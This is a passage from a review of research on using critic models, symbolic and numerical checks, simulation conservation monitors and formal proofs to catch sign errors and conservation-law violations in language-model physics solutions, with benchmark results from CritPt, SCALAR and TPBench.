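With outside reviewers, the solver tried again only if the final list contained mistakes. Gemini 2.5 Pro then graded the solutions against references on six criteria, which combine into a score out of 100. Mathematical accuracy counts for 30 percent, and completeness and clarity also count, so a one-point gain doesn't mean one more correct answer per hundred.

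The table shows how each kind of review changed the score on easy, medium and hard problems, in that order.

| Solver | Self-review | One reviewer | Three reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | +2.1, +3.6, +0.8 | +2.7, +2.3, +1.8 | +3.5, +2.6, −0.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −1.2, +0.7, −1.1 | −0.5, +3.6, −2.4 | +0.7, +3.3, −0.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.0, −1.6, −1.2 | +0.5, −1.0, +2.7 | +1.4, −1.2, −3.1 |
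| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | +10.0, +5.3, +3.3 | +8.8, +6.5, +3.7 | +10.3, +7.0, +7.5 |
| QwQ-32B | +0.3, −0.1, +4.7 | +0.5, +0.2, −0.4 | +0.9, +1.0, +7.1 |
| o4-mini | −4.1, −0.9, −1.3 | −0.8, −0.3, +0.5 | +0.1, +0.9, +1.8 |

Self-review lowered the score in 9 of the 18 cases, while a single reviewer lowered it in 6 and three reviewers lowered it in 4. Outside critics also tended to do better than self-critique in the mathematics experiments.

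The average gain from three reviewers shrank as problems got harder, from 2.8 points on easy problems to 2.3 on medium ones and 2.0 on hard ones, although Siddique and colleagues write that the advantage grows. Two models, Phi and QwQ, gained a lot on hard problems, but three of the other four lost points. The hard group contains only about 100 problems.

Phi accounts for much of the average gain. Without it, the three averages fall to 1.3, 1.3 and 0.9. Phi initially scored lower on easy problems than on medium ones, then gained 10 points on the easy ones from self-review alone. Some of that gain may come from fixing badly formatted first answers rather than correcting the physics.

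The results for o4-mini, an OpenAI model, show why the separate criteria matter. Self-review lowered its overall score from 85.9 to 84.6, largely because its answers became less complete and less clear, but its mathematical accuracy rose slightly, from 4.17 to 4.22 out of 5. With three reviewers, its overall score rose to 86.8 and its mathematical accuracy to 4.24. The gain in accuracy with three reviewers is fairly unlikely to be chance (p = 0.006), but the evidence for the gain in overall score is weaker (p = 0.04). Siddique and colleagues report significance tests only for this model.

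Filtering the objections did not remove every false alarm. In one sample problem, a ring-shaped coil encloses 0.02 cubic meters with an average energy density of 70 joules per cubic meter. o4-mini correctly used the product, 1.4 joules, to find the current, 17.6 amperes. The reviewers objected that the energy is not spread evenly through the coil. This is true but irrelevant, because the average density times the volume gives the total energy however it is spread. The objection passed the filter, and the system prompted o4-mini to solve the problem again.

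The reference solutions contain errors too. One sample entry concerns a wire of radius 5 mm that produces heat throughout its volume while its surface stays at 180 °C. The reference gives the temperature 3.5 mm from the center as 178.86 °C. But heat flows from hot to cold, so the inside of the wire must be hotter than its surface. The standard formula is

T = Tₛ + q(R² − r²)/4k

where Tₛ is the surface temperature, q the heat produced per unit volume, R the wire's radius, r the distance from the center and k the thermal conductivity. With the values in the problem, it gives about 207 °C. Gemini, which had tidied up the references for the researchers, noted in this one that something needed correction but left the solution as it was. The grading instructions treat the reference as definitive, so a solver could lose points for the right answer.

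None of the six criteria scores sign errors or conservation-law violations separately. A flipped sign would mostly lower the score for mathematical accuracy, which covers arithmetic slips and wrong units as well. An energy balance that fails because the solver chose the wrong law would also lower the score for formulas and principles.

### Feedback on the first wrong step

Other researchers have used a critic to train a solver instead of reviewing its finished work. Jaiswal, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Reason, Reward, Refine*, trained four small models, with 1 to 3.8 billion parameters, on 2,494 physics problems. During training, GPT-4o compared each solution with the reference and identified the first wrong step. It also classified the error, which determined the feedback:

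| Type of error | Feedback to the solver |
|---|---|
| Misunderstood problem | An instruction to reread the question |
| Wrong concept | The relevant law, retrieved from a collection of formulas |
| Wrong calculation | The correct result, computed by running code |

The solver then tried again and received a reward of e/(n + 1), where n is the number of steps and e is the position of the first wrong one. In a ten-step solution, the reward is 0.27 if the first error is in step 3 and 0.82 if it is in step 9. A solution without errors receives 1. An early sign error therefore lowers the reward more than a late one, even if the two are equally easy to fix.

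After training, the models solved five sets of test problems without any critic. Their average accuracy was 11 to 21 percentage points higher than that of the original models with step-by-step prompting. Training on worked solutions alone made little difference to two of the models, raised one by 5 points and lowered the other by 5. The models seem to have learned something from feedback on wrong steps that they did not learn from imitating worked solutions, although Jaiswal and colleagues trained each model only once.

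People also classified the errors in wrong answers to one set of 370 problems. The share of Phi-3.5 Mini's wrong answers that contained a calculation error fell from 57 to 24 percent. Its total number of wrong answers also fell, so these figures imply that calculation errors dropped from about 38 to 11 per 100 problems. The same arithmetic gives a decrease for all four models. Conceptual errors were more persistent, and for Qwen 2.5 they rose from about 27 to 33 per 100 problems.

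Neither sign errors nor conservation-law violations have their own category. A lost minus sign in the algebra would count as a calculation error, but a misunderstood sign convention could count as a conceptual one. Calculation errors fell the most consistently, which is still encouraging for ordinary sign slips.

It is less clear whether the feedback on calculations caused that drop, because Jaiswal and colleagues did not test the three kinds of feedback separately. They also did not record how accuracy changed between the first and second attempts during training, so we can't tell how often a model repaired an error after being told where it was. Because GPT-4o had the reference solution, its feedback is weak evidence of how well a critic would find the same errors in a derivation whose answer nobody knows.

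## Critic loops on graduate and research-level physics

Research-level derivations are usually longer than exam solutions, and real research has no marking scheme. Two projects tested critics on physics closer to this level. In *When Does Critique Improve AI-Assisted Theoretical Physics?*, Niarchos, Papageorgakis and colleagues (2026) ran 2,700 dialogues in which the critic could read the reference solution. Hugging Face's *physics-intern* (2026) describes a system whose critic has no answer to consult, but the system also plans, runs code and reviews each result.

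### A critic that can read the answer

In SCALAR, a system from Niarchos and colleagues, a solver acts as a student, a critic acts as a teaching assistant, and a judge grades each attempt. After an attempt, the critic comments and the solver tries again. The dialogue ends when the judge passes a solution, the score stops improving, or the solver has made four attempts (five for one solver).

They used three problems from standard graduate textbooks:

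- the correlation between the values of a quantum field at two points that light cannot connect
- the lifetime of a heavy particle that decays into two lighter ones
- a string theory exercise on how various quantities behave when the coordinates are rescaled

The solvers were the 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, an 8-billion-parameter variant of it, and Claude Haiku 4.5. The larger DeepSeek model critiqued both DeepSeek solvers, and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 critiqued Haiku. All four models are well behind the current frontier.

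Each solver had one of 12 personas, such as a meticulous expert or a skeptical student, and each critic had one of five tones, from lenient to adversarial. Each solver took part in 900 dialogues, with five repeats of every combination on every problem.

The judge gave up to 50 points for correctness and up to 10 each for rigor, logical flow, justification, completeness and physical consistency. To pass, a solution needed at least 80 points in total, including at least 40 for correctness, and a final answer equivalent to the reference. A solution with a wrong sign in its final answer therefore failed regardless of its score.

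### What the dialogues achieved

The larger DeepSeek model's average score rose from 67.3 on the first attempt to 80.7 on the last, and it solved the problem in 65.7 percent of its runs. The smaller one gained almost as many points but ended at 76.6 and solved the problem in 52.4 percent of its runs. The table gives the percentage of runs solved, as judged by QwQ-32B, another open model.

| Problem | DeepSeek 8B | DeepSeek 70B | Haiku |
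|---|---|---|---|
| Particle decay | 54.3 | 90.7 | 86.6 |
| Field correlation | 69.0 | 64.7 | 88.0 |
| String theory | 34.0 | 41.7 | 30.9 |

These percentages include runs that passed on the first attempt, before the critic had commented. This was common when the larger DeepSeek model solved the decay problem. The rise in the average score is a better measure of improvement during the dialogue, but it also includes the benefit of having more attempts. Niarchos and colleagues did not test a solver that tried again without feedback.

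The stopping rule also helps the critic. The judge ends the dialogue as soon as a solution passes, so the critic can almost never cause the solver to abandon a right answer. The early self-correction studies that relied on an answer key had the same advantage.

On the string theory problem, the dialogue tended to stall. Niarchos and colleagues sorted the attempts by score and calculated the average change in score on the next attempt. For both DeepSeek models, this change fell to zero near a score of 63, even though the larger model has nearly nine times as many parameters. On the decay problem, the small model stalled near the same score, while the large one kept improving.

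I am cautious about interpreting the shape of these curves. Even if the critic achieved nothing, scores that fluctuated around 63 would tend to rise after low scores and fall after high ones, which would also make the average change zero near 63. Either way, feedback had stopped helping on average, although the larger model eventually solved this problem in 42 percent of its runs.

The study's main limitation is that the critic could see the reference solution, although it was told not to reveal it. Niarchos and colleagues compare this arrangement to supervised tutoring. The critic's comments, like GPT-4o's feedback in the training experiment by Jaiswal and colleagues, are therefore weak evidence of how well a critic would do without an answer. A critic for open problems would need something else to rely on, such as the symbolic checks that another group tried on TPBench, a set of theoretical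 physics problems.

Because the critic had the answer, the failures are more informative than the successes. The larger DeepSeek model still failed 58 percent of its string theory runs. Some critics may have misinterpreted the reference, but the result suggests that these solvers often could not correct their errors even with well-informed feedback.

### Harsh critics and careful personas

Harsh criticism never reliably gave the best results. For Haiku, average scores were higher when the critic was lenient, taught by asking questions, or had no particular tone than when it was strict or adversarial. These differences are unlikely to be chance (p = 0.0009), but the share of problems solved did not differ clearly (p = 0.27). For the two DeepSeek solvers, tone had no reliable effect on either measure.

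SCALAR's critics could check an objection against the correct solution before raising it. A harsh critic that has only the derivation and an instruction to challenge every claim will probably raise more false alarms, and so might do more harm.

The solver's persona made even less difference. For the larger DeepSeek model, the average scores of the 12 personas ranged from 69.4 to 74.1, a spread consistent with chance (p = 0.99). One reasoning style included the instruction "Verify signs, prefactors, and limits before proceeding." Users often add such reminders to their prompts, but this one had no measurable effect on the score. It may still have prevented a few sign errors, because the score covers much more than signs.

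### One percent or thirty-one

Haiku's result on the string theory problem depends almost entirely on the judge. Sonnet, which judged the original dialogues, passed about 1 percent of the 300 runs, while QwQ-32B passed 31 percent of the same transcripts.

The scoring method may explain part of the gap, because a regraded run counts as solved if any attempt in it passes. Sonnet almost never approved an attempt, so few of these dialogues ended early and QwQ often made several attempts, any of which could count. The problem is also hard to grade. It states some of the results and asks the solver to confirm them, so comparing final formulas is not enough.

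Niarchos and colleagues chose QwQ as the common judge because its scores broadly agreed with their own review of unusual and ambiguous cases. When they changed judges, dialogue still produced an overall gain, but the ranking of the two DeepSeek solvers did not hold. The larger solver's advantage may therefore partly reflect how QwQ scores answers.

### Error flags without counts

The judge's instructions cover wrong signs and conservation laws more directly than the published results do. The ten points for physical consistency depend on units, limiting cases and physical plausibility, but the instructions for this score don't mention conserved quantities.

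The decay problem shows what such a score can detect. Suppose a particle of mass M decays into two identical particles of mass m, and μ is the strength of the interaction. In units where the speed of light and Planck's constant (divided by 2π) are 1, the lifetime is

τ = 8πM / (μ²√(1 − 4m²/M²))

Conservation of energy forbids the decay when M is less than 2m. The formula is consistent with this, because the lifetime grows without limit as M falls towards 2m. With a plus sign under the root, the lifetime would stay finite at that point, so checking this limit would reveal the wrong sign. The check would not reveal a missing factor of 2, which is easy to lose here because the two decay products are identical.

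The judge also flags specific types of error, including sign errors and violations of Ward identities, which are equations that follow from the conservation of charge. Niarchos and colleagues do not report how often the judge raised either flag. The Ward identity flag probably rarely applied, because none of the three problems involves a charged particle. Comparing the sign flags on the first and last attempts would show how often wrong signs disappeared during the dialogue, which the average scores cannot show.

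### Nine roles and a list of sanity checks

physics-intern divides the work on a problem among nine roles. Each role is a separate call to the same model, with its own instructions and only the context it needs.

| Role | Task |
|---|---|
| Surveyor | Lists relevant methods and known pitfalls |
| Planner | Writes the strategy and the sanity checks |
| Orchestrator | Decides what to do next |
| Researcher | Derives results on paper |
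| Computer | Writes and runs Python code |
| Reviewer | Tries to refute each new result |
| Senior critic | Looks for contradictions and a failing strategy |
| Adjudicator | Rules on objections to results that have passed review |
| Formatter | Writes the final answer |

When the researcher or the computer produces a result, the reviewer marks it as verified, refuted or inconclusive. A verified result becomes an "established result" that later steps can build on. The senior critic can still challenge it, and the adjudicator then decides whether to withdraw it.

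The sanity checks are tests that the final answer must pass, and they can cover units, symmetry, limiting cases and conservation laws. The computer tests its own results against the list, and the critic can object when a check fails. This division of labor is close to the one Lu and co-authors suggest in their position paper. The list can also include conservation laws from the start, whereas LOCA's reviewers consider one only if the solution uses it.

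### A fidelity of 25

Hugging Face illustrates the system with a problem from CritPt, a benchmark of research-level physics. Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2025) published the answer to this problem as an example in *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* and kept the other 70 answers private.

The problem concerns qubits, the units of information in a quantum computer, which noise easily corrupts. A circuit stores two qubits of information in four physical ones and uses a fifth to check for errors. The circuit has five gates that can fail, each with probability p and in one of 15 equally likely ways. If the checks detect an error, the user discards the state and starts again. The task is to find the fidelity, the probability that a state is right given that it passed the checks. Each gate has 16 possible outcomes, including no error, so there are 16⁵ combinations, or about a million.

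The correct answer has the form F = 1 − A/B, where

A = (16/25)p² − (128/125)p³ + (2048/3375)p⁴ − (32768/253125)p⁵

B = 1 − (68/15)p + (704/75)p² − (32768/3375)p³ + (253952/50625)p⁴ − (262144/253125)p⁵

A is the probability that a harmful error slips through, and B is the probability that the state passes the checks.

Some properties of this formula can be worked out without it. Without noise, the fidelity must be 1. The circuit is designed so that a single gate error is either detected or harmless, so damage requires at least two gate errors, and for small p the loss of fidelity starts with a p² term. At p = 1, the noise leaves the state almost random among four possibilities, so the fidelity should be about a quarter.

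Gemini 3 Flash on its own solved the problem in 2 of 40 attempts. Most of its answers were simply F = 1, which would mean that noise does no damage at all. One of the others was

F = 225(p − 5)²(p − 15) / (16p³ − 240p² + 1200p − 3375)

At p = 0, this gives 25, but a probability can't exceed 1. The table shows the results of the three checks on these answers and on two variants added for comparison.

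| Answer | Value at p = 0 | Term proportional to p | Value at p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct formula | 1 | No | 0.25 |
| F = 1 | 1 | No | 1 |
| Gemini's formula | 25 | Yes | 21 |
| Gemini's formula divided by 25 | 1 | Yes | 0.84 |
| Correct formula with a plus before the p³ term in A | 1 | No | −16 |

The most common wrong answer and the formula with the wrong sign both pass the first two checks, but fail the one at p = 1. Flipping any single sign in the correct formula moves the value at p = 1 far from 1/4. Testing only the case without noise would miss nearly all of these sign errors.

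The full system solved the problem in all 20 of its runs. In one run, the critic wrongly reported that the correct formula gives a fidelity of about 6.78 at p = 15/16 and recommended withdrawing the result. The adjudicator repeated the calculation, got 0.25, and dismissed the objection.

The critic chose a good test but got the arithmetic wrong. At p = 15/16, all 16 outcomes at each gate are equally likely, so the state is completely random and the fidelity must be exactly 1/4. Code can evaluate the formula instantly, so it makes sense to have a critic propose such tests and code run them.

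### What the critic contributed

Hugging Face compared four ways of using Gemini 3 Flash on this problem:

| System | Success rate |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 5% |
| Repeated sampling, with answers combined over several rounds | 35% |
| AutoPhysicist, a single manager that creates helpers as needed | 85% |
| physics-intern | 100% |

Repeated sampling cost about 20 times as much as a single attempt. It often failed because most of the first answers were F = 1, which was wrong, so combining them repeated the error.

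The difference between 85 and 100 percent is less certain than it looks, because a system with a true success rate of 90 percent would have about a one in eight chance of solving the problem 20 times in a row.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the critic's effect. Both physics-intern and AutoPhysicist can run code, and this problem mostly requires counting a million cases correctly. In the original tests by Zhu and colleagues, GPT-5 had no critic and solved the problem in none of five attempts without code and four of five with code.

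Hugging Face describes three of the successful runs step by step. In each, the first fidelity the system calculated was already correct, and the adjudicator dismissed all three of the critic's objections. A longer run, published separately, includes a result that the system withdrew after a critique. An ablation like the one on Physics Supernova, removing the reviewer and critic but keeping the code, would show how much those two components added.

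### Results on the full benchmark

More than 50 physicists wrote the CritPt problems from their own research, spending an average of over 40 hours on each. Each answer is a number, formula or short program, which software compares with a private reference answer. In 2025, GPT-5 had the highest score of any model without tools, at 5.7 percent.

physics-intern raised the scores of all three models that Hugging Face tested on the whole set:

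| Model | Alone | With physics-intern |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.6% | 15.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 8.0% | 21.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17.7% | 31.4% |

The gain for Gemini 3.1 Pro is about ten problems out of 70. That put the system first on the leaderboard in May 2026, less than one problem ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro.

The scores for the models alone come from a leaderboard where they can't run code. In the tests by Zhu and colleagues, code alone raised GPT-5's score from 5.7 to 10.6 percent, an increase of 86 percent. physics-intern raised the scores of the two Gemini models by a similar proportion, about 80 percent. The models differ, so the similarity doesn't prove that code explains the whole gain. The missing comparison is a Gemini model with Python and no critic.

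Much of Kimi's gain with physics-intern came from avoiding a limit on output length. When Hugging Face ran Kimi alone on its own hardware, the model hit the 65,536-token limit on 56 of the 70 problems without giving an answer. It got 4 of the other 14 right. physics-intern spreads the work over about 32 calls per problem, each with its own limit, and solved 15 problems. Had Kimi finished every problem with the same accuracy as on those 14, it would have solved 20 without any critic. The problems it finished were probably easier than the rest, so the true figure would be lower, but there is no way to tell from these runs how much criticism helped.

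In the run with Gemini 3.1 Pro, the critic raised 234 objections. Most concerned strategy or coordination and went to the planner. About 15 percent, or roughly 35, challenged established results, and the adjudicator upheld 60 percent of those.

That 60 percent is the share of objections that another call to the same model upheld. It doesn't measure the critic's precision, because nobody could compare the disputed results with the private answers. Every upheld objection overturned something the reviewer had verified, so either the reviewer had approved about 20 faulty results or the system withdrew some sound ones.

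Hugging Face gives a wrong sign as its first example of how a long derivation can fail, but does not count errors by type or report how often a conservation check failed. The benchmark can't provide these figures, because its server accepts only complete sets of answers and returns a single total. One of the 70 problems is about conservation of angular momentum in beams of light, but outsiders can't find out whether the system solved it.

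Stronger solvers may benefit less. In preliminary tests, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 seemed to gain less from physics-intern than the Gemini models did. This fits the earlier example of the weak and strong solvers.

### Doubts about CritPt's scores

Newer models have outscored physics-intern without any such system around them. Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the original problems with 35.7 percent, according to *CritPt Benchmark*, a leaderboard run by the independent testing company Artificial Analysis.

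*Is Physics Dead?* (Sous, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 32 percent on CritPt and that GPT-6 Astra did no better. These scores are surprisingly low for models that do so well elsewhere. Astra, for example, solved nearly all the problems in TheoPhysEval.

Sous was one of the physicists behind the Yale re-grading, which also covered CritPt. The team did not have the official answers, so its experts worked out their own for 56 of the 70 problems. They then repaired unclear questions and dropped two that they could not fix. As Ansari and colleagues report, the scores rose sharply:

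| Model | Original scoring, 70 problems | Expert answers, 54 problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.3% | 87.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 28.6% | 78.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17.7% | 54.6% |

Leaving out 14 problems can't explain the difference. Before the experts repaired any questions, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 82.6 percent on the 56 they had examined. Even if it had failed the other 14, its score on the full set would have been 66 percent. Ansari and colleagues attribute most of the gap to differences in evaluation. They had seen grading software on other benchmarks reject correct answers. Some official answers could also be wrong, but nobody can confirm that while the answers remain private. Tool access may also have contributed, since the team let GPT-5.6 Sol use tools on at least two other benchmarks.

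The new answers and repaired questions added 37 points to Gemini 3.1 Pro's score, while physics-intern added 14 under the original scoring. If the original grader rejected many correct answers, some of physics-intern's gain may come from giving answers in a form that the grader accepts. physics-intern has a formatter for this task, which can send the work back if the established results don't provide what the answer template requires.

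A revised version of the benchmark, CritPt v2, has since come out. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* reports that at CritPt v2's release, seven frontier models solved 30 of its 70 problems in all five attempts. Each must therefore have scored at least 43 percent, more than any model has scored on the original. CritPt v2 also lets models run code, so the higher scores could come from the revised problems, the code, or both.

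## Checks by calculation, simulation and formal proof

The critic in physics-intern chose a good test for a correct formula, but objected to the formula because it got the arithmetic wrong. Software does arithmetic reliably, but a person or, more often, a model must first translate the derivation into code, which can introduce new errors.

### Turning a line of algebra into a test

Suppose a derivation contains the step

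a − (b − c) = a − b − c

Suppose the right-hand side of a step is written as a − b − c when it should be a − b + c. A program can test the step by symbolically subtracting the right side from the left and simplifying the result, which should be zero. Here the result is 2c, twice the term with the wrong sign, which also shows where to look for the error.

If the software can't simplify the difference, it can substitute random numbers. With a = 7, b = 3 and c = 2, the left side is 6 and the right side is 2. One clear mismatch refutes the step, and the system can send that mismatch back to the solver. Agreement at several random points is strong evidence that the step is correct.

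If the model that writes the code drops the brackets from a − (b − c) and enters the left side as a − b − c, the code accepts the wrong step. It also flags the correct result, a − b + c, as an error.

Unstated assumptions can also be lost when a derivation is translated into code. The step √(x²) = x is right if x is a length, but if x is a negative coordinate, the root is −x. A program that tests only positive numbers will miss the sign error when x is a negative coordinate, and one that tests negative numbers will flag a correct step as wrong when x is a length.

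### Symbolic checks on TPBench

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Scaling Techniques in Theoretical Physics*, tested checks of this kind on TPBench. They used SymPy, a free library for symbolic algebra. The two hardest levels of the benchmark supplied 14 problems (level 4) and 11 problems (level 5). For each one, a model wrote 50 solutions, and the researchers compared several ways of choosing among them:

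- **Majority vote.** The most common answer wins.
- **Yes/no check.** The model judges each distinct solution ten times, and the one with the most approvals wins.
- **SymPy check.** The model splits each distinct solution into steps, writes and runs a script for each calculation, and compares the output with the step. It then passes or fails the whole solution. This also happens ten times.

In a separate test of revision, the model summarized its reasoning and tried again for up to four more rounds. The table gives the percentage of problems solved at level 4, then level 5.

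| Method | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o4-mini | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt (average) | 63.3, 29.3 | 53.0, 21.1 | 13.1, 1.5 |
| Four rounds of revision | 68.6, 28.2 | 52.9, 20.0 | 21.4, 1.8 |
| Yes/no check | 71.4, 27.3 | 64.3, 18.2 | 7.1, 0 |
| Majority vote | 78.6, 36.4 | 71.4, 27.3 | 35.7, 9.1 |
| SymPy check | 71.4, 54.5 | 71.4, 36.4 | 57.1, 9.1 |
| At least one of the 50 solutions correct | 85.7, 63.6 | 78.6, 54.5 | 85.7, 18.2 |

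A majority vote would also achieve part of Gemini 2.5 Pro's gain from 29.3 to 54.5 percent. Over both levels, the model solved 16 of the 25 problems with the SymPy check and 15 with the vote. The margins for the other two models were one problem and three.

The SymPy check did much better than the yes/no check, with which Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 13 problems and Gemini 2.0 Flash only 1. Code therefore seems to help a model judge its own solutions, but the SymPy check also made the model read each solution step by step. Gao and colleagues credit both the code and the step-by-step reading, and did not test them separately.

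Simple revision achieved little. The researchers don't establish why, but their instructions may explain it. Each new round gave the model the problem, a summary of the previous conclusion and a request to rethink, without telling it whether or where its answer was wrong. The summary may also have left out the line with the mistake. A wrong draft can also make the model more likely to repeat the error, as in the experiments of Cheng and colleagues. The SymPy check doesn't show that better feedback would have solved this, because it was used only to select solutions and sent nothing back for repair.

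In one example, the scripts caught an extra factor of σ in a solution to a problem about the distribution of galaxies. The problem required integrating x times a bell curve of width σ, starting from a cutoff. The solution gave σ²/√(2π) times an exponential, while SymPy gave σ/√(2π) times the same exponential. A units check would have missed the error because σ has no units in this problem. The verifier also caught an error in a related integral and rejected the solution.

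The model missed another error in the same solution. The last line, as published, contains 1 + erfc(y), but the preceding identity gives 1 + erf(y). Since erfc(y) = 1 − erf(y), the slip changes the constant and reverses the sign of erf(y). The model put the correct erf(y) into its script, so it tested a formula that wasn't in the solution and marked the step as correct.

In a harder example, one "script" contained only comments, in which the model had worked out the algebra itself. SymPy has no general way to check advanced path integrals or the tensor algebra of general relativity. The verifier sometimes penalized correct steps that it couldn't test.

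### What the tool contributes

An earlier study, *CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023), compared self-correction with and without tools. In question answering, ChatGPT's average score rose by 7.7 points when it could search the web and by 2.3 points when it couldn't. The tool mattered even more in a test of toxic language, where feedback from a toxicity scorer cut the probability of toxic output from 19 to 4 percent. Without the scorer, it rose to 22 percent.

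The results for mathematics were less clear. On GSM8K, ChatGPT wrote short programs to solve the problems. Its accuracy rose from 72.5 to 78.2 percent when it saw the results of running them, and to 77.0 percent when it did not. An older model gained 2.1 points with the results and lost 1.8 without them.

A program with a flipped sign usually runs normally and prints a plausible number, so running it may not reveal the error. The check is much more useful if the code tests a relation that the sign error would break.

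### Telling drift from a violation

A simulation can finish without an error message and still produce wrong output. *PRBench* (2026), a test in which agents reproduce results from physics papers, reports that agents typically accept such output as valid. *Evaluating LLM-generated code for domain-specific languages* (2026), which covers simulations of molecules, recommends monitoring the energy and momentum of each run.

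Such a monitor compares the current total with the starting total. For mass, *PDE-SHARP* (2025) uses

|M(t) − M(0)| / M(0)

and gives similar formulas for momentum and energy. These can serve as feedback to a model that writes simulation code.

A small change in total energy doesn't prove that the code is wrong. Most simulations advance in short time steps, and the approximation at each step can add or remove a little energy. We can distinguish this drift from a real violation by rerunning the simulation with shorter steps.

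In this example, a 1 kg mass on a spring has acceleration −x at position x, and its energy at velocity v is ½v² + ½x². It starts at rest at x = 1. The simulation covers one second with the simplest method, which at each step adds velocity times the step length to the position and acceleration times the step length to the velocity. The table shows how much the energy grows with the correct equation and with the sign of the acceleration flipped.

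| Time step (seconds) | Acceleration −x | Acceleration +x |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.5% | 242% |
| 0.01 | 1.0% | 272% |
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 276% |

When the sign is right, making the steps a tenth as long cuts the drift to about a tenth, but with the wrong sign the growth settles near 276 percent however short the steps are. A fixed tolerance is less informative. With a 5 percent tolerance, correct code would fail at the longest step, and a sign error in a very small term could still pass.

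Some software hides conservation errors by correcting the total as it runs. In an example from *SEAM* (2026), a fluid solver redistributes mass whenever the change exceeds a tolerance, which restores exact conservation. After that, the solver can no longer be tested by checking the total, but it can be tested by checking the size of the corrections, which the system can record.

A monitor also needs the right formula for the total. If the code has the wrong sign in both the force and the spring's stored energy, ½v² − ½x² stays constant and the monitor detects no error, even though the spring pushes instead of pulls. For fluid simulations, *Re4* (2025) suggests checking after the complete update, because a successful pressure calculation doesn't ensure that the final velocities conserve the fluid's volume.

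### What simulation checks have caught

*AutoMOOSE* (Manna, Chan and Sankaranarayanan, 2026) presents a system of six agents that write, run and review simulations of the internal structure of metals. One agent, the Skeptic, tests finished runs against conservation laws, limiting cases and scaling relations. Of 25 tasks on crystal grain growth, 19 produced a completed run with measurable growth, and 15 of those passed every physical test.

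This model of grain growth has no conserved quantity to monitor, so the four failures at that last stage provide no evidence about conservation. A separate simulation of an iron–chromium alloy does conserve its composition. The total drifted by about six parts in a million, so the monitor confirmed a good run rather than catching a violation.

Better evidence comes from a checker that examines a simulation's equations instead of monitoring totals. The checker, described in *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026), works with MOOSE, the simulation software that AutoMOOSE also uses. MOOSE input files list the terms of the equations as separate items. The checker reconstructs the equations from the input and compares them with the intended ones, without running the simulation.

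The software was tested on 1,313 changes to the physics in expert-written inputs, such as deleting a term, changing a coefficient or reversing the sign of a chemical reaction. A reversed sign can make a substance build up when it should decay. The software flagged 1,286 of the changes, couldn't resolve the other 27, and accepted none. The unresolved changes were all deleted terms or altered material coefficients, so it caught every reversed reaction sign. It also raised no false alarms on 962 rewrites that left the physics unchanged.

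The software checked inputs written by three language models and found that 41 to 60 percent of those that ran solved a different problem from the one requested. The figure was 68 percent for the newer GPT-6 Sol with its reasoning turned off. These figures depend on expert specifications, which also contained errors, and one revision corrected 38 reaction terms.

A user who asks a model for a simulation usually has no expert specification. Song and colleagues therefore had models write down their own reading of the request, checked the code against it, and sent the models a report of the differences. Repair lowered GPT-5.4 mini's score in 35 cases. In 28 of these, the model had misread the request and introduced new errors by following the report. Reports based on the expert specification helped all four models tested more than self-checking did.

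### An error in the two-Higgs-doublet model

A proof checker such as Lean tests a whole argument instead of single formulas. In *Formalizing the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean*, Tooby-Smith (2026) found an error this way in a widely cited 2006 paper.

The model adds a second set of Higgs fields to the Standard Model of particle physics. Its potential gives the energy for each value of the fields, and a stable potential must have a floor, a value below which it never falls. We can write it as

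V = K·J₂(k) + K²·J₄(k)

where K is a positive number that measures the size of the fields, k is a vector of length at most 1 that describes their relative arrangement, and J₂ and J₄ depend only on k. The 2006 paper claimed that the potential is stable exactly when, for every k, either J₄ is positive, or J₄ is zero and J₂ is not negative.

This condition ensures that V has a lower bound for each k, but not that a single bound holds for every k. Tooby-Smith's counterexample has J₂ = k₂ and J₄ = (1 − k₁)², where k₁ and k₂ are components of k. When J₂ is negative, the minimum of V for a given k is −J₂²/4J₄. If we set k₁ = cos θ and k₂ = −sin θ, this is roughly −1/θ² for small angles. V is zero at θ = 0, but its minimum is near −100 at θ = 0.1 and near −10,000 at θ = 0.01, and it keeps falling as the angle shrinks.

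Tooby-Smith found the error while adding standard results to Physlib, a library of physics in Lean. He had chosen the 2006 paper because it seemed easy to formalize and likely to be correct. The paper's claim that the potential is stable exactly when its condition holds requires a proof in both directions. Stability implies the condition, but the converse is false, and Lean verified the counterexample. Tooby-Smith also proved a corrected condition, which requires a single constant c such that, for every k, J₄ is not negative and J₂² ≤ 4cJ₄ wherever J₂ is negative.

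A numerical test could easily have missed this error, since every k it tried would have had a lower bound. The error probably has little practical effect, because it affects only potentials on the border between stable and unstable. It did not involve a wrong sign or a conservation law. Tooby-Smith, who did not use AI extensively, believes it is the first non-trivial error in a research-level physics paper found by formal verification.

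### Testing a formula for gluons

Known relations can also test a new result, even when there is no reference solution. In *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero*, Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues (2026) studied gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. An amplitude is a number from which physicists calculate the probability of a process. Physicists had often assumed that, in the simplest approximation, the amplitude is zero when one gluon has negative helicity (a spin direction) and the rest have positive helicity.

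Guevara and colleagues showed that it can be nonzero when the gluons' momenta line up in a special way. GPT-5.2 Pro conjectured a formula for any number of gluons in one such region, and an internal OpenAI model proved it. Apart from standard factors, the formula gives only +1, −1 or 0, so a sign error would change every nonzero result. The researchers tested it against several known relations:

| Test | What it requires | What it could rule out |
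|---|---|---|
| Berends–Giele recursion | Agreement with a calculation that builds up from fewer gluons | Any wrong value, if the recursion is right |
| Cyclicity | The same value wherever the list of gluons begins | Little by itself, since the researchers used it to extend the formula to other regions |
| Reflection | Reversing the list changes the sign if the number of gluons is odd | A wrong sign in one order relative to its reverse |
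| U(1) decoupling and Kleiss–Kuijf relations | Certain sums over different orders equal zero | Wrong relative signs or sizes |
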